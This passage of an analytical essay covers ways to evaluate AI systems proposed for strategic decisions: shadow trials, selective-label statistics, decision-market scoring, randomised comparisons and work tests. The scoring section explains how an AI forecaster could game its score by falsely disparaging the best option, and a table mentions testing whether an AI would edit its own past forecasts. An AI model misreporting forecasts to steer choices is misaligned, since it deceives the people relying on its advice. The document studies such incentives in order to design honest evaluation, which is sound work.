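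Hospitals don't yet agree on what a silent trial should measure. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review led by the university's researchers, which found no formal guidelines and large differences between trials. Some trials used measures with no clinical value, and others gave no details of how the model performed in the clinic. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals underuse silent trials, which can also test data security, fairness to local patients and whether a system fits into the staff's work.

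The Toronto researchers measured more than accuracy. They compared results by sex, ultrasound machine and postal code, and found that the software took less than a minute to produce a prediction. They also surveyed 44 patients and families, 68% of whom supported using AI in their care. But no silent trial can directly show what happens once people see the predictions. *High Time for Pathology AI* gives the example of workload, since an AI can't save pathologists time while its output is hidden from them.

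### Cases from government and boardrooms

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a shadow test of a model for allocating rental assistance. Using data available on 1 September 2022, the model listed 100 people at risk of becoming homeless within a year. The existing process continued to decide who received help. By the end of August 2023, 22 of the 100 had used homelessness services. The existing process had targeted few of the people on the list.

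This is a shadow record because the researchers fixed the predictions in advance, kept them out of the decisions and published the result. It shows that the model could find people at high risk whom the existing process mostly missed. It doesn't show that rental assistance would have kept them housed, which the researchers planned to test in a randomised trial. It also covers many small decisions of one kind, which are much easier to score than a decision to enter a market.

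Companies have also brought AI into strategic decisions, but these cases provide much less evidence. In October 2025, Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's state holding company, gave an AI system called SKAI a vote on its board. BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026) reports that SKAI took part in six meetings, each with three to seven items. It voted for nearly every item, as did the other directors, so a program that approved everything would have almost the same record.

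The vote also created a legal problem. According to TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*, Kazakhstan's financial regulator told a shareholders' association that only a natural person may be a company director. An AI can submit sealed recommendations without being a director.

International Holding Company (IHC), an investment group in Abu Dhabi, has an AI observer called Aiden Insight on its board. It can't vote, but the minutes record its contributions, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward Thinking Boards Are Using AI*. Those minutes could provide a dated record of its advice. But IHC (2025) says in a press release that its executives have implemented the system's recommendations, so the recommendations were not sealed from the decision-makers.

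*The AI director that never cast a vote* (Institute of Directors, New Zealand, 2026) reports a talk by technology specialist Brandon Hutcheson about an unnamed European family company. Its board had to decide on a €140 million plan to automate two plants and on what to do with €600 million in reserves. For six months, an AI system read the board's papers and followed its meetings without contributing. It then began pointing out patterns in the directors' discussions, but it never recommended or ranked any option.

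| Case | Were recommendations sealed? | Did anyone score them? | What is public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental-assistance model | In effect, since the existing process continued without them | Yes, after a year | The result for all 100 people |
| SKAI | No, it voted with the directors | The report gives no scores | A count of meetings and a summary of votes |
| Aiden Insight | No, executives acted on them | The press release gives no scores | General claims by the company |
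| Family company's AI | It made none | There was nothing to score | One speaker's account |

None of the three boardroom accounts contains a sealed and scored record of strategic recommendations. A vendor can cite them as evidence that boards have been willing to use such systems, but not that the systems judge well.

### Why agreement proves little

When most of the managers' decisions are "no", a high rate of agreement with them is not evidence that the AI has good judgment. Suppose the managers consider 40 countries in a year and enter four. A system that always answers "stay out" will agree with them on 36 of the 40, or 90%. A system that picks four countries at random will agree with them on 82% on average.

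The more often the AI agrees with the managers, the less its accuracy can differ from theirs. If the managers are right about half of all proposals and the AI disagrees with them on 10%, its accuracy must be between about 40% and 60%. If it always agreed with them, it would be exactly as good as they are, and the retailer would gain only speed and lower costs. This limit applies to the number of correct decisions, not the money at stake, so a single disagreement could still ruin the company.

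The AI may also agree with the managers only because it imitates their past choices. It could have learned from old board papers that they like countries with rising wages and low rents, and recommend those countries without understanding why they suit the retailer. If a new tax makes such countries unprofitable, the managers may notice and choose others, while the AI keeps recommending the same kind.

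Silent trials in medicine have this problem as well. When the Toronto model predicted surgery, it was counted as correct if surgeons later operated. Kwong and colleagues acknowledge that the decision to operate depends on patients' preferences, surgeons' judgment and changing guidelines. A model that learned to predict unnecessary operations would have scored well. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* used a somewhat more independent measure, length of hospital stay, although doctors influence that too. Over six months in 2024, a hidden model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions, and the researchers compared its predictions with the actual stays.

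Human decisions can also be a poor standard for judging an AI. *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* (Smolina, 2026) reports that investigators detained Samruk-Kazyna's chief executive in November 2026 on suspicion of a corruption-related offence, and that the country's president then called the fund "a symbol of economic inefficiency". This doesn't show that any of the proposals SKAI supported were bad, but evaluators shouldn't treat the board's votes as correct answers and credit SKAI for matching them.

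### Why disagreements are hard to settle

Disagreements are more informative, but the retailer carries out only the managers' choice. Suppose the year's 40 proposals turn out as follows.

| | Managers enter | Managers stay out |
|---|---|---|
| **AI would enter** | 2 countries, with results | 3 countries, without results |
| **AI would stay out** | 2 countries, with results | 33 countries, without results |

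The AI and the managers disagree about five countries, and the retailer opens stores in only two of them. As with a backtest, the retailer can use the record to test the AI's objections to the managers' ideas, but not the AI's own ideas, such as entering Vietnam. At two usable disagreements a year, collecting the 67 needed to confirm the modest edge considered earlier would also take more than 33 years. The retailer can partly address these problems by deciding some disputed cases at random.

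It could instead ask someone to estimate how stores in Vietnam would have done, but the estimate would mostly reflect that person's opinion of Vietnam. The family company's figures have the same weakness. Hutcheson said that the company's decisions to postpone a project or run a pilot first had been right only two times out of ten over the previous decade, at an estimated cost of €380 million. Both figures depend on someone's judgment of what the company would have earned from projects it had not carried out at the time.

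Investors can avoid much of this problem by keeping a paper portfolio, a dated list of trades that nobody makes, valued later at market prices. If an investment committee buys shares in one airline and the AI prefers another, both share prices will be public a year later. The price of the second airline's shares doesn't depend on whether the committee bought a few of them, so that price can substitute for the kind of result the retailer was missing.

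Paper portfolios can still overstate a system's performance because they often ignore fees and assume that someone would have sold at the quoted price. If buying enough shares would have pushed the price up by 5%, a paper profit of 4% would have been a loss. Paper portfolios also work poorly for private companies and property, where an investor who turns down a deal may never learn what it was worth.

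### Decisions without consequences

In a shadow test, the AI never has to deal with the results of its own choices. Suppose it recommends in March that a retailer expand into Vietnam, but the managers choose Portugal. When they ask the AI about Spain in September, it advises a company with stores in Portugal and none in Vietnam. It never has to decide whether to rescue a struggling chain in Hanoi that opened on its advice, so the retailer never learns how well it would make that decision.

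Running an AI in parallel with human decision-makers can hide how its small errors would accumulate if it were in charge. Developers can test driver-assistance software this way in shadow mode, comparing what it would have done with what the driver did. Suppose the software would drift 10 centimetres too far left every second. In shadow mode, the driver keeps the car in its lane, so each comparison starts from a good position and shows an error of only 10 centimetres. If the software were driving, the car would be a metre off course after ten seconds. Similarly, an AI strategist could slightly underestimate opening costs in each new country until the retailer it advises runs short of cash.

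The AI also has no reason to save money that it isn't really spending. It might recommend entering ten countries in a year when the retailer can afford four. To make the AI choose, the retailer can give it an imaginary budget equal to the managers' real one and deduct the cost of each recommendation. But the retailer still has to guess how much the imaginary stores would have earned, and no competitor will cut prices in response to a recommendation in a sealed file.

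### How people can spoil the comparison

Managers may decide differently once they know that someone is comparing them with an AI. In the family company, according to IoD, the two most talkative directors' share of the speaking time fell from nearly two-thirds to well under half within four meetings. The board took roughly twice as long to agree on contested items, and it sent back two recommendations that it might otherwise have approved, asking for more evidence.

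Those directors saw the AI's measurements after every meeting, so a sealed test should have a weaker effect. But the retailer's managers might still prepare more thoroughly than usual, or avoid a bold choice that could look foolish beside the AI's. The trial would then compare the AI with managers who are being unusually careful and may relax when it ends. The retailer can check for this by comparing how many proposals the managers approved, and how accurate their sales forecasts were, before and during the trial.

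A leaked recommendation does more damage. Suppose that without a leak, the AI and the managers would agree on 30 of the 40 proposals. If the managers see the AI's answers and adopt them in half of the other ten cases, agreement rises from 75% to 87.5%, although the AI's judgment hasn't changed. Some managers may instead reject the AI's advice to show their independence. The retailer should ask all managers after each decision whether they knew or guessed what the AI had recommended, and report those cases separately.

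Leaked forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. El Arab and colleagues describe research showing that a successful medical model can appear to get worse after doctors start using it. If the model predicts that a patient will deteriorate and the doctors prevent it, the prediction looks like a false alarm. If the forecast that the Polish stores will miss their target stays sealed, managers can't act on it, so the retailer can score it fairly.

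### What shadow running can establish

Shadow running works best for forecasts of events that the retailer's choice doesn't affect. Where one retailer opens stores has almost no effect on whether rents in Hanoi will rise by more than 5% next year, or whether Poland will raise its minimum wage. The retailer can therefore score these forecasts even for the 36 countries it doesn't enter. It should be more careful with forecasts of whether a rival will open in Hanoi, since the rival may be waiting to see what the retailer does.

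Five such questions for each of 40 countries would give 200 forecasts a year. Suppose the AI gives a probability of about 70% in 50 of them. If it is well calibrated, about 35 of those events should happen, but chance could easily produce anything from 29 to 41, even if the events were independent. A year of shadow running can therefore reveal severe overconfidence, for example if only 20 of the 50 events happen, but it can't show that the AI is calibrated to within a few percentage points.

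The retailer should repeat this check every year, because calibration can fail while other measures look fine. El Arab and colleagues cite a study in which a model's calibration got worse while its ability to rank patients by risk stayed fairly stable. After a recession begins, the retailer's AI might likewise still rank Poland above Greece correctly but overstate the chance of success in both.

For stores that do open, the retailer needn't wait for the final result if early sales have predicted final results well in the past. *AI as an intervention* likewise suggests that a silent trial can measure an early outcome correlated with the one that matters.

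The retailer can check the AI's consistency without waiting for outcomes. After sealing the AI's answer, it can give the same version of the AI the same proposal reworded or with its sections reordered. It should also rerun the original proposal, because an AI's answers can vary from one run to the next. If the AI recommends entry in 19 of 20 runs on the original but in only 11 of 20 when the risks come first, the order of the sections is affecting its judgment. The rules should specify which run counts as the official answer, so that nobody can choose the most flattering one later.

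The retailer can also compare the AI's reasons with the managers' and list the facts that only one side noticed. In the family company, the AI traced the directors' resistance to automation to a failed project twenty years earlier, which the minutes had mentioned 17 times in a decade. But it missed the plant's importance to the town, where the company was the largest employer, and a director's objection on those grounds changed the plan. It also treated the €600 million reserve as money to invest, while the directors valued it as protection against a takeover or a bad year. The retailer should verify each fact on the list, because an AI can invent a convincing detail about Polish planning law.

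*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends recording how often a hidden medical model is given patients it isn't equipped to assess. For the retailer, the equivalent of such a patient is a country without reliable data on rents or wages. If the AI is as confident about that country as it is about Poland, the retailer has found a serious fault without opening a store there.

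Finally, shadow running measures how much would change if the AI took over. In the example above, the AI would have entered five countries and the managers entered four, but only two countries were on both lists. The executives can then examine each disagreement. If the three countries that only the AI chose were all in Asia, where the retailer has no warehouses, they would know that delegating to this AI also means building a supply chain there.

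## Finding out about the options not taken

In the shadow trial, the AI would have entered three countries that the managers turned down, and the retailer never found out how stores there would have done. Better record-keeping can't help, because there were no results to record. Researchers have found partial solutions, most of which decide some cases at random.

### Why the missing results mislead

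Statisticians call known outcomes "labels", and call them selective when earlier decisions determined which outcomes anyone could observe. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes this problem. Bail is the standard example. When a judge releases a defendant, the court later learns whether that person commits a crime or misses a hearing, but nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

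An evaluator can't ignore the missing cases, because people often base decisions on information that isn't recorded. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that judges probably do this when they release defendants. The retailer's managers do it too. Suppose they visit two sites in Kraków with the same rent and the same number of passers-by, and reject one because half the shops on the street are empty. The archive then contains results only for sites that passed such a visit, and most of those did well. An AI that judges sites only by rent and passers-by will do better in a backtest than it would if it chose sites itself.

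Lakkaraju and colleagues' solution, called contraction, relies on some judges releasing more defendants than others. It needs courts to assign cases more or less at random, so that each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Suppose two judges each see 1,000 defendants. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 120 commit crimes. The lenient judge releases 900. An algorithm ranks those 900 by risk and hypothetically jails the riskiest 100. If 90 of the remaining 800 committed crimes, the algorithm did better than the strict judge. Each released 800 people from a similar group of 1,000, and the court knows what the algorithm's 800 did because the lenient judge actually released them.

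Contraction can't test the algorithm on the 100 people whom even the lenient judge jailed, so it works only for algorithms at least as strict as that judge. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reports that, within that limit, the method showed that algorithms could do better than some judges at reducing repeat offending. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) also relied on the near-random assignment of bail cases. It warns that, besides the outcome the algorithm predicts, a judge may also care about other things, such as violent crime in particular or racial inequity. A judge who is weighing several aims can therefore look bad at predicting one of them.

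The retailer has one management team and enters four markets a year, so contraction won't work for choosing countries. It might work for choosing store sites within a country, if the retailer randomly assigned hundreds of candidate sites to regional managers and some managers approved many more sites than others.

Another approach is to fill in the missing results. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that some cases never get the other decision, as when an offender is ineligible for bail, and proposes using agreement among experts to infer some of the missing results. If every manager would reject a site beside a motorway junction, the retailer could record it as a failure. This is reasonable for training a model but a poor way to test whether an AI is better than the managers, because the AI would be marked wrong whenever it disagreed with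 all of them.

An evaluator who makes no such assumption gets only a range. In the earlier backtest on 100 old proposals, the AI approved 37. The managers had approved 12 of these, of which eight succeeded, and had rejected the other 25. The AI's success rate was 22% (8 / 37) if all 25 would have failed and 89% (33 / 37) if all 25 would have succeeded. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives conditions for replacing such a range with a single estimate. Within any group of cases with the same recorded information, the decision must have been unrelated to the outcome, and either decision must have been possible. The first condition does not hold because of the managers' visit to Kraków.

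### How a forecaster can talk down the best option

The retailer could also ask the AI for a conditional forecast for each country. As in a backtest, the retailer can test only the forecast for the country it chooses, but here the forecasts influence that choice.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999. A company would run one prediction market for each option, choose the option with the best forecast and cancel all bets on the others. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how an expert could exploit such a market. For example, a company is choosing between solar and wind energy, and the market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind 40%. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third.

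If the expert says that wind is the better investment, the company picks wind. The expert earns no points, because the market awards points for improving a forecast and the wind forecast was already right. If the expert corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, which the expert considers the worse investment. The expert then gains an expected 2/9 of a point for the correction.

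A single AI scored by the Brier rule has a similar incentive to misreport. Suppose the retailer has committed to entering either Poland, where the true chance of success is 60%, or Portugal, where it is 5%. If the AI reports both figures honestly, the retailer enters Poland and the AI's expected score is 0.24. If it reports 2% for Poland instead, the retailer enters Portugal and nobody tests the false forecast about Poland. The AI's expected score improves to about 0.05 because failure in Portugal is easy to predict.

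If a developer trains a system on such scores, or a retailer tries many versions and keeps the one with the best score, the process favors versions that steer the choice towards predictable options, even if none of them sets out to deceive anyone.

### Keeping every option possible

Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can reward honest forecasts about every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Suppose two experts disagree only about Vietnam, and the retailer is certain not to enter Vietnam. The retailer then sees the same results and gives a particular forecast the same score, whichever expert makes it. So no scoring formula can ensure that both experts score best by forecasting honestly. The proof allows rare exceptions for a single expert.

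Randomising is not enough by itself. Suppose the retailer enters the country with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other country 10% of the time. With ordinary Brier scores, honesty gives the AI an expected 0.22 and disparaging Poland gives it 0.10, so the lie still pays. The remedy is to divide each score by the probability of the choice that the retailer made. An honest AI's expected score is then

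0.9 × (0.24 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.0475 / 0.1) ≈ 0.29

The probabilities cancel, so the total is what the AI would have scored if the retailer had entered both countries and tested both forecasts. Disparaging Poland now gives an expected score of 0.62, because the retailer occasionally tests the false 2% forecast, which then counts ten times.

Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If students know which question is likely to be picked, they neglect the others. If any question might be picked, and the assistant gives more weight to questions that were less likely to be picked, each student's expected grade is the same as if the assistant had graded everything.

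The drawback is that the retailer must sometimes enter the country it expects to do worse. It can make this rarer, but *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, an earlier paper by Chen, Kash and colleagues, showed that as the chance of choosing that country approaches zero, the most the retailer might have to pay the experts grows without limit. A track record has a similar problem. If Portugal had a 1% chance and the draw selected it, the AI's score on that one forecast would count a hundred times, enough to outweigh 25 years of market entries. The experts must also trust the retailer to abide by the draw. If it redraws whenever it dislikes the result, Portugal's chance is really zero and the experts lose their incentive to be honest about it.

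Several papers propose ways to avoid the lottery. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) uses other forecasters' reports in place of the results nobody sees. Like reciprocal scoring, this method can't correct a mistake that all the forecasters share.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) has two or more advisers compete, so that one's gain is another's loss. If Poland is hard to predict, it is hard for all of them, and none gains by steering the retailer to Portugal. The retailer uses the most favorable forecast for each country, so one adviser can't eliminate Poland by disparaging it. An adviser who exaggerates Poland's prospects may get it chosen but will then tend to lose to a more accurate rival. In theory, the retailer can always pick the best option, though advisers built on the same model may again share their mistakes.

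An adviser may also have its own stake in the decision. A vendor that sells warehouse software only in Europe has a reason to forecast poor results in Vietnam, however the retailer scores its forecasts. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes compensating experts for what they lose when the decision goes against their interests. The retailer could do this only if it knew what those interests were worth.

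### Rewarding the recommendation instead

A retailer that only wants to know which country to enter doesn't need an honest forecast for every country. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies a company that always follows the recommendation of an expert, who picks one option and predicts its result. The company can give the expert an incentive to recommend the option the expert believes is best, without using any lottery.

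The method amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Suppose each share pays €1 for every €1 million of profit from the new stores. The first share costs €1, the second €2 and so on, and these prices are the same whichever country the expert recommends. An expert who expects profits of €5.5 million will buy five shares, since the sixth would cost €6 and return €5.50 on average. The number of shares bought therefore shows roughly how much profit the expert expects. An expert who owns shares also gains most by recommending the most profitable country. A developer can use the same formula to award points to an AI in training, since an AI has no money to spend.

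The company can learn only the expected value of the recommended option this way. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that it can't also reward accurate predictions of other things, such as how much profits will vary, without giving the expert a reason to recommend options whose results are easy to predict. If the retailer is worried about ruin, it should therefore make the expert's points fall steeply when losses threaten the company, instead of separately rewarding accurate forecasts of disaster. If it uses several experts, it must also stop them from betting against the project, because an expert who gains from the project's failure has a reason to recommend the project.

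These mechanisms give a forecaster a reason to report what it believes, but its beliefs may be wrong. A system that sincerely but wrongly expects Vietnam to earn €50 million will buy a lot of shares and lose money. The retailer still needs enough results to find out that the system's forecasts are wrong.

### When a conditional forecast is not a causal one

Even an honest and accurate conditional forecast can point to the wrong decision. Suppose a retailer is considering opening stores in Vietnam, and a trade deal with the country has a 50% chance of going through. The stores would have a 70% chance of success with the deal and 30% without it, so if the retailer committed to entering today, its chance of success would be 50%. But the board will probably wait for news of the deal, and the AI's forecast accounts for this, giving the board a 90% chance of entering if the deal goes through and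 a 10% chance if it fails.

When asked for the chance of success *if the retailer enters*, the AI should say 66% (0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30%), because entry would be a sign that the deal had gone through. The forecast is well calibrated, but a board that treats it as a reason to enter immediately is mistaking evidence about the trade deal for an effect of its own decision.

A forecaster can also underestimate an option. If a company enters new countries only when sales at home are collapsing, its entries will tend to fail, and a forecaster that learns this pattern will advise against an entry that would have helped.

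A lottery removes the confusion, because a random draw reveals nothing about trade deals or sales at home. The retailer can ask the AI how likely success is if the draw picks Vietnam tomorrow. If the retailer won't use a lottery, it should at least tell the AI everything the board knows and ask immediately before the decision.

### Letting a lottery settle disagreements

Random draws are more practical for choosing store sites than for choosing countries. Suppose the retailer has already entered Poland and is opening stores in many towns. The AI and the managers each name a site for every planned store. In 100 towns the two sites differ, and the retailer chooses between them with a random draw that gives the AI's site a 20% chance. A store counts as a success if it reaches its first-year sales target.

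| | Times followed | Successes | Chance of being followed | Estimated success rate in all 100 towns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 20 | 12 | 0.2 | (12 / 0.2) / 100 = 0.60 |
| Managers | 80 | 40 | 0.8 | (40 / 0.8) / 100 = 0.50 |

This inverse-probability estimate counts each success at one of the AI's sites as five, because the AI's site had a one-in-five chance of being drawn. The results here match the plain success rates, 12 out of 20 and 40 out of 80, because every town had the same odds.

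The weights matter when the odds of following the AI differ between towns. Suppose the retailer had given the AI a 50% chance of being followed in each of 50 low-rent towns and a 10% chance in each of 50 high-rent towns. If it followed the AI in 25 low-rent towns, with 20 successes, and in five high-rent towns, with two, the unweighted success rate would be 22 / 30, or 73%. Low-rent towns are overrepresented in that figure. The weighted estimate corrects for this and gives (20 / 0.5 + 2 / 0.1) / 100, or 60%.

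The basic formula can be inaccurate when the draw is unlucky. If the draw had followed the AI 25 times in the first example, with 15 successes, the formula would give 0.75, although 15 out of 25 is still 60%. Analysts often correct this by dividing by the sum of the weights, here 25 / 0.2 = 125, instead of by the number of towns.

With that correction, the standard error of the 10-point difference between the AI and the managers is

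√(0.6 × 0.4 / 20 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 80) ≈ 0.12

A 95% interval runs from about −14 points to +34, so the AI could be much better than the managers or noticeably worse. If the true gap is 10 points, the retailer would need about 940 disagreements under the cautious draw to have an 80% chance of detecting it with the one-sided 5% test used earlier. With an even draw, it would need about 610, but more stores would depend on an unproven system at any one time.

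Forecasts can make the test more precise. Before the draw, a separate model could forecast how well a store in each town will do, and the analysts could then compare results with those forecasts. If the forecasts explained 30% of the variation in results, the standard error would fall from 0.12 to about 0.10, about the same gain as adding 43 towns. The forecasts must be based on the town and not the winning site, because the AI should get credit for choosing a better site.

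*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) uses a form of this adjustment that leaves the estimate unbiased even when the language model's predictions are poor. This safeguard is necessary because, as *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) warns, such predictions are typically biased and their accuracy varies a lot from person to person. That paper's method corrects them with the trial's own data.

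Events after the draw can also bias the comparison. If the store managers know that the AI picked their site, they may work harder to prove it right or wrong. And if two new stores compete for the same customers, a good choice by the AI can make a choice by the managers look bad. The retailer should hide who picked each site and leave out towns close together.

### Judges with and without an algorithm

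Some organisations can't let a machine decide even a random fifth of their cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) presents a method they can use, in which a human makes every decision but sees the AI's recommendation only in randomly chosen cases.

They used it to analyse a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, the judge decides whether an arrestee must deposit cash bail or can leave on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores the risk of missed hearings, new crimes and new violent crimes from the arrestee's age and criminal history, and a second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. In 1,891 first-arrest cases, whether the judge saw the recommendation was decided at random. Arrestees were not supposed to know whether the judge had seen it, so that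 it could affect their behavior only through the judge's decision.

Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as correct if the judge required cash from someone who would have misbehaved on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who behaved. This definition runs into the selective labels problem, because nobody knows how the people who had to post cash would have behaved on a signature bond. But the *difference* between the two groups of cases is still measurable.

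To see why, suppose each group has 100 arrestees. We don't know how many in each group would behave on a signature bond, but random assignment makes the number the same in both. Of the people who would behave, the judge gives signature bonds to 55 without the recommendation and 58 with it. The judge therefore wrongly requires cash from three fewer people with the recommendation, whether the unknown number is 60 or 90.

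In the trial, seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it in about 76% of cases instead of 70%, but did not significantly change how often the judge was right.

The same data can partly show what would have happened if the formula had replaced the judge. The judge, who did not see the formula's recommendations, decided differently in 284 of 943 cases. In 195 of these, the formula recommended cash and the judge gave a signature bond, so the court saw how the arrestee behaved. Only the other 89 cases, where the formula recommended a signature bond and the judge required cash, lack the outcome needed to assess the formula's choice.

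Suppose that 5% of the 195 later committed a violent crime, about the rate in the whole sample. The formula would have been right in roughly 10 of those cases and the judge in roughly 185. Even if the formula was right in all 89 unknown cases, the judge would have made 86 more correct decisions. So we can sometimes tell which made better decisions without knowing every outcome. For violent crime, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the formula alone would have made significantly more mistakes than the judge, mainly by requiring cash from people who would have caused no trouble. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results.

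This is better evidence than most comparisons of people and algorithms, because the random assignment removes the need to guess what the judge knew. But it doesn't show that the formula is worse at telling dangerous people from harmless ones. The formula recommended cash in about 37% of those 943 cases, and the judge required it in 25%. If only 5% of arrestees would commit a violent crime, anyone who requires cash from 37% must be wrong about at least 32% of arrestees, however well they rank people by risk. A rule that gave everyone a signature bond would be wrong only 5% of the time, which is also better than the judge. The result depends heavily on treating the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, and a less strict threshold might have made the formula look much better. Ben-Michael and colleagues provide a way to vary how much weight each kind of mistake gets, and they present these results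 as an illustration based on interim data.

Human judges are also an imperfect benchmark. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports economist Ashesh Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct.

The retailer could copy the Wisconsin design by showing its managers the AI's site recommendations in a random half of towns. This would show whether the advice helps the managers, but it would reveal less about whether to let the AI decide, because the retailer would see results for the AI's picks only where the managers agreed with them. Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest letting the AI overrule people only in the types of case where it would do better even under the least favorable assumption about the missing outcomes.

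### Predicting experiments that someone has already run

A completed randomised experiment shows the effect of an action, so a tester can use it to check a model's causal judgment. The tester describes the experiment to the model, asks what the treatment did, and compares the prediction with the result. This avoids the problem of the untaken option because the experimenters gave the treatment to some people and withheld it from others. *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (2025) cites an early example, a 2024 technical report by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues on using language models to predict the results of social science experiments.

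Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, applied an automated version of the test to 276 field experiments from well-known economics papers. Field experiments on people's behavior are conducted in real settings instead of a laboratory. The predictions were right 78% of the time, but experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas were especially difficult to predict. That matters for market entry because foreign customers' reactions to a new shop can depend on social norms.

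The 78% should be compared with a baseline. If 70% of published experiments find that the treatment worked, a program that always predicts success will be right 70% of the time. Leakage is also a problem with experiments from famous papers, and the best control is to use experiments with unpublished results. A retailer may have dozens of these in its files, such as old tests of discounts, opening hours and shelf layouts.

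Predicting the direction of an effect is also easier than predicting its size, and decisions usually depend on size. Suppose a discount must raise sales by at least 5% to pay for itself. The AI predicts a rise of 8%, and the experiment finds 2%. A test that checks only the direction would count the prediction as correct, but a retailer that acted on it would lose money. Testers should record the average error in percentage points and check whether the predictions are consistently too large. If an AI's predicted effects are typically four times the real ones, dividing them by four could make them useful, but no single correction will work if they are too large for some products and too small for others.

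Ordinary forecasting skill is also easy to mistake for causal judgment. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* includes a trial that measured whether making scientific papers free to read increases their citations, and used the papers' abstracts to help predict citation counts. A model could predict very well which papers will be cited most and still be unable to predict whether free access makes a difference. Likewise, an AI could predict which of the retailer's stores will sell the most but be very bad at predicting how a discount will change their sales. The retailer should therefore score the predicted *difference* in sales between stores with the discount and stores without it.

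A good score on such tests is a reason to take an AI's causal claims more seriously. But experimenters mostly study things they can change for some people and not others, over a few weeks or months. An AI's success at predicting the effect of a discount is little evidence that it can predict how a competitor will respond to a new chain of stores.

### What an organisation can leave to chance

The best choices to randomise are small ones that an organisation makes often, can easily reverse and can judge within months. For the retailer, these include store sites, discounts, opening hours and the size of the first order. When the AI and the managers consider the options nearly equal, neither side expects to lose much by choosing between them by lottery. But the results will apply only to such close calls, and won't show who is right when the two sides strongly disagree.

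For larger decisions, the retailer can sometimes randomise timing or order. If it has decided to enter both Poland and Portugal within two years, it can choose at random which to enter first. Comparing the two countries while it has entered only one gives some evidence about the effect of entering, but very weak evidence, because there are only two countries. A retailer introducing a new pricing system in 60 towns can learn far more by randomising the order of the towns, because during the rollout it can compare the towns that have the system with those still waiting for it.

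Nobody will decide on a merger or a war by lottery. The theory requires a real chance of taking each option, and no board would let a random number commit it to an acquisition it expected to be ruinous. Even if one did, it would learn the result of only one merger. The board can, however, randomise choices within the merger, such as which of the acquired firm's offices to move onto the new accounting system first.

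## Work tests and expert review

In a work test, the AI does tasks like those the organisation wants to delegate, and people judge the output or compare it with a known answer. A board can use these tests to see how an AI handles merger decisions, even though it would never decide a real merger at random. The retailer could run dozens of them before its next Polish store opens. But a five-year plan for Vietnam has no known answer to check against, so the judges have to go by the quality of the work, which they can misjudge.

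### A testing programme

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Greenblatt and Stastny, 2026), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out a programme of such tests. It considers a much larger delegation than the retailer's, in which AI systems would take over nearly all the work of making later AI systems safe, including the strategic decisions. Most of the tests would also suit a company.

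| Test | Greenblatt and Stastny's example | A version for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute field | Research in string theory, where human experts can check the work | Expansion within the home country, which the managers know well |
| Trial on the real task | Smaller problems in safety research | Choosing suppliers for one Polish town |
| Narrow interview | Conceptual problems on which people have already reached a judgment | Picking the riskiest of three leases and explaining why |
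| Unpublished research | Findings that two research groups, MIRI and CLR, never released | Private studies of why past entries failed |
| Untrained forecasting | Forecasts from a system that never practised forecasting | Sales forecasts from such a system |
| Temptation | An easy chance to reach a goal by unwanted means | A chance to edit its own past forecasts |

A substitute field is useful only if the AI doesn't already know the answers. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest controlling what goes into the AI's training data, or using a model with a very early training cutoff, and then seeing how much progress it makes from the field's confused beginnings. They expect this to be the most thorough kind of test, but laborious to set up. Testing on unpublished research takes less preparation, since the AI can't have read a private study.

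The forecasting test also measures whether a system can work out how to do an unfamiliar job well. The tester gives the system a huge amount of computing power and asks for the best forecasts it can produce. A capable and willing system might train a copy of itself to forecast, notice that its practice questions differ from the real ones, and adjust for the difference. The test won't work on a system that has already been trained for forecasting tournaments, because a good score may reflect only that training.

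Greenblatt and Stastny say strategic decisions are among the hardest things to test in these ways. Historical examples are less helpful, and success at string theory is weaker evidence that a system will make strategic choices sensibly and in good faith. If strategy is the only thing they can't test, they would let people keep making those decisions for a while and delegate the rest, though this would be somewhat slower. For the retailer, that would mean letting the AI estimate rents and sales while the managers still choose the countries. This is sensible advice, but it leaves open whether the AI should choose the countries.

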